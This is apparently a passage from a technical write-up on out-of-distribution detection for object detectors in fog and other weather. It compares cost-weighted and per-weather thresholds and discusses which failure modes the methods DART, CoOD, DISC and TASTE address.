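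The team now proposes choosing the threshold by how many false detections a miss is worth, instead of by a fixed miss rate. If an operator would accept λ false detections to avoid one missed object, the network should keep a box when its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), or 9.1% for λ = 10. With λ fixed, separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought no gain. The weighted total of misses and false detections was between 2% lower and 3% higher than with one shared threshold. The probabilities are still inaccurate in fog, where 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% threshold were real.

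### What separate thresholds would do for an out-of-distribution detector

The same procedure could set the alarm threshold of an out-of-distribution detector. In the introductory example, raising the threshold to suit dense fog made the detector miss nearly all dogs in clear weather. With one threshold for dense fog and a lower one for clear weather, the detector catches 91% of dogs in clear weather.

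How well the detector catches dogs in fog depends on how fog changes their scores. If fog adds 3 to their scores too, their mean rises from 3 to 6 and the detector again catches 91% of them at the higher threshold. If their mean stays at 3 because fog hides what makes them unusual, the detector catches only 5%, the same rate at which it flags empty streets. Calibrating on foggy streets without dogs would not reveal which case applies.

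### Which failures the repairs address

DART mainly addresses the third failure, in which weather makes new objects hard to tell from known ones. It should also reduce false alarms in harmless weather once its prototypes have adapted to it. It does not help when harmful weather goes undetected, because it treats the current weather as normal and raises no alarm when fog makes the network misclassify known objects.

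CoOD is also meant to reduce false alarms on familiar objects and keep new ones detectable, but the evidence for it comes from restyled pictures. DISC could help with the third failure because its output could determine whether the vehicle slows down for fog or stops for an object. Separate thresholds reduce false alarms in weather the operator has calibrated for, but they help detect new objects only if those objects still stand out in the fog.

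Only TASTE directly targets the first failure, in which harmful weather raises no alarm. It is also meant to prevent false alarms in harmless weather. Its digit experiment supports both aims, but its weather results don't separate the images the network got wrong from those it got right.
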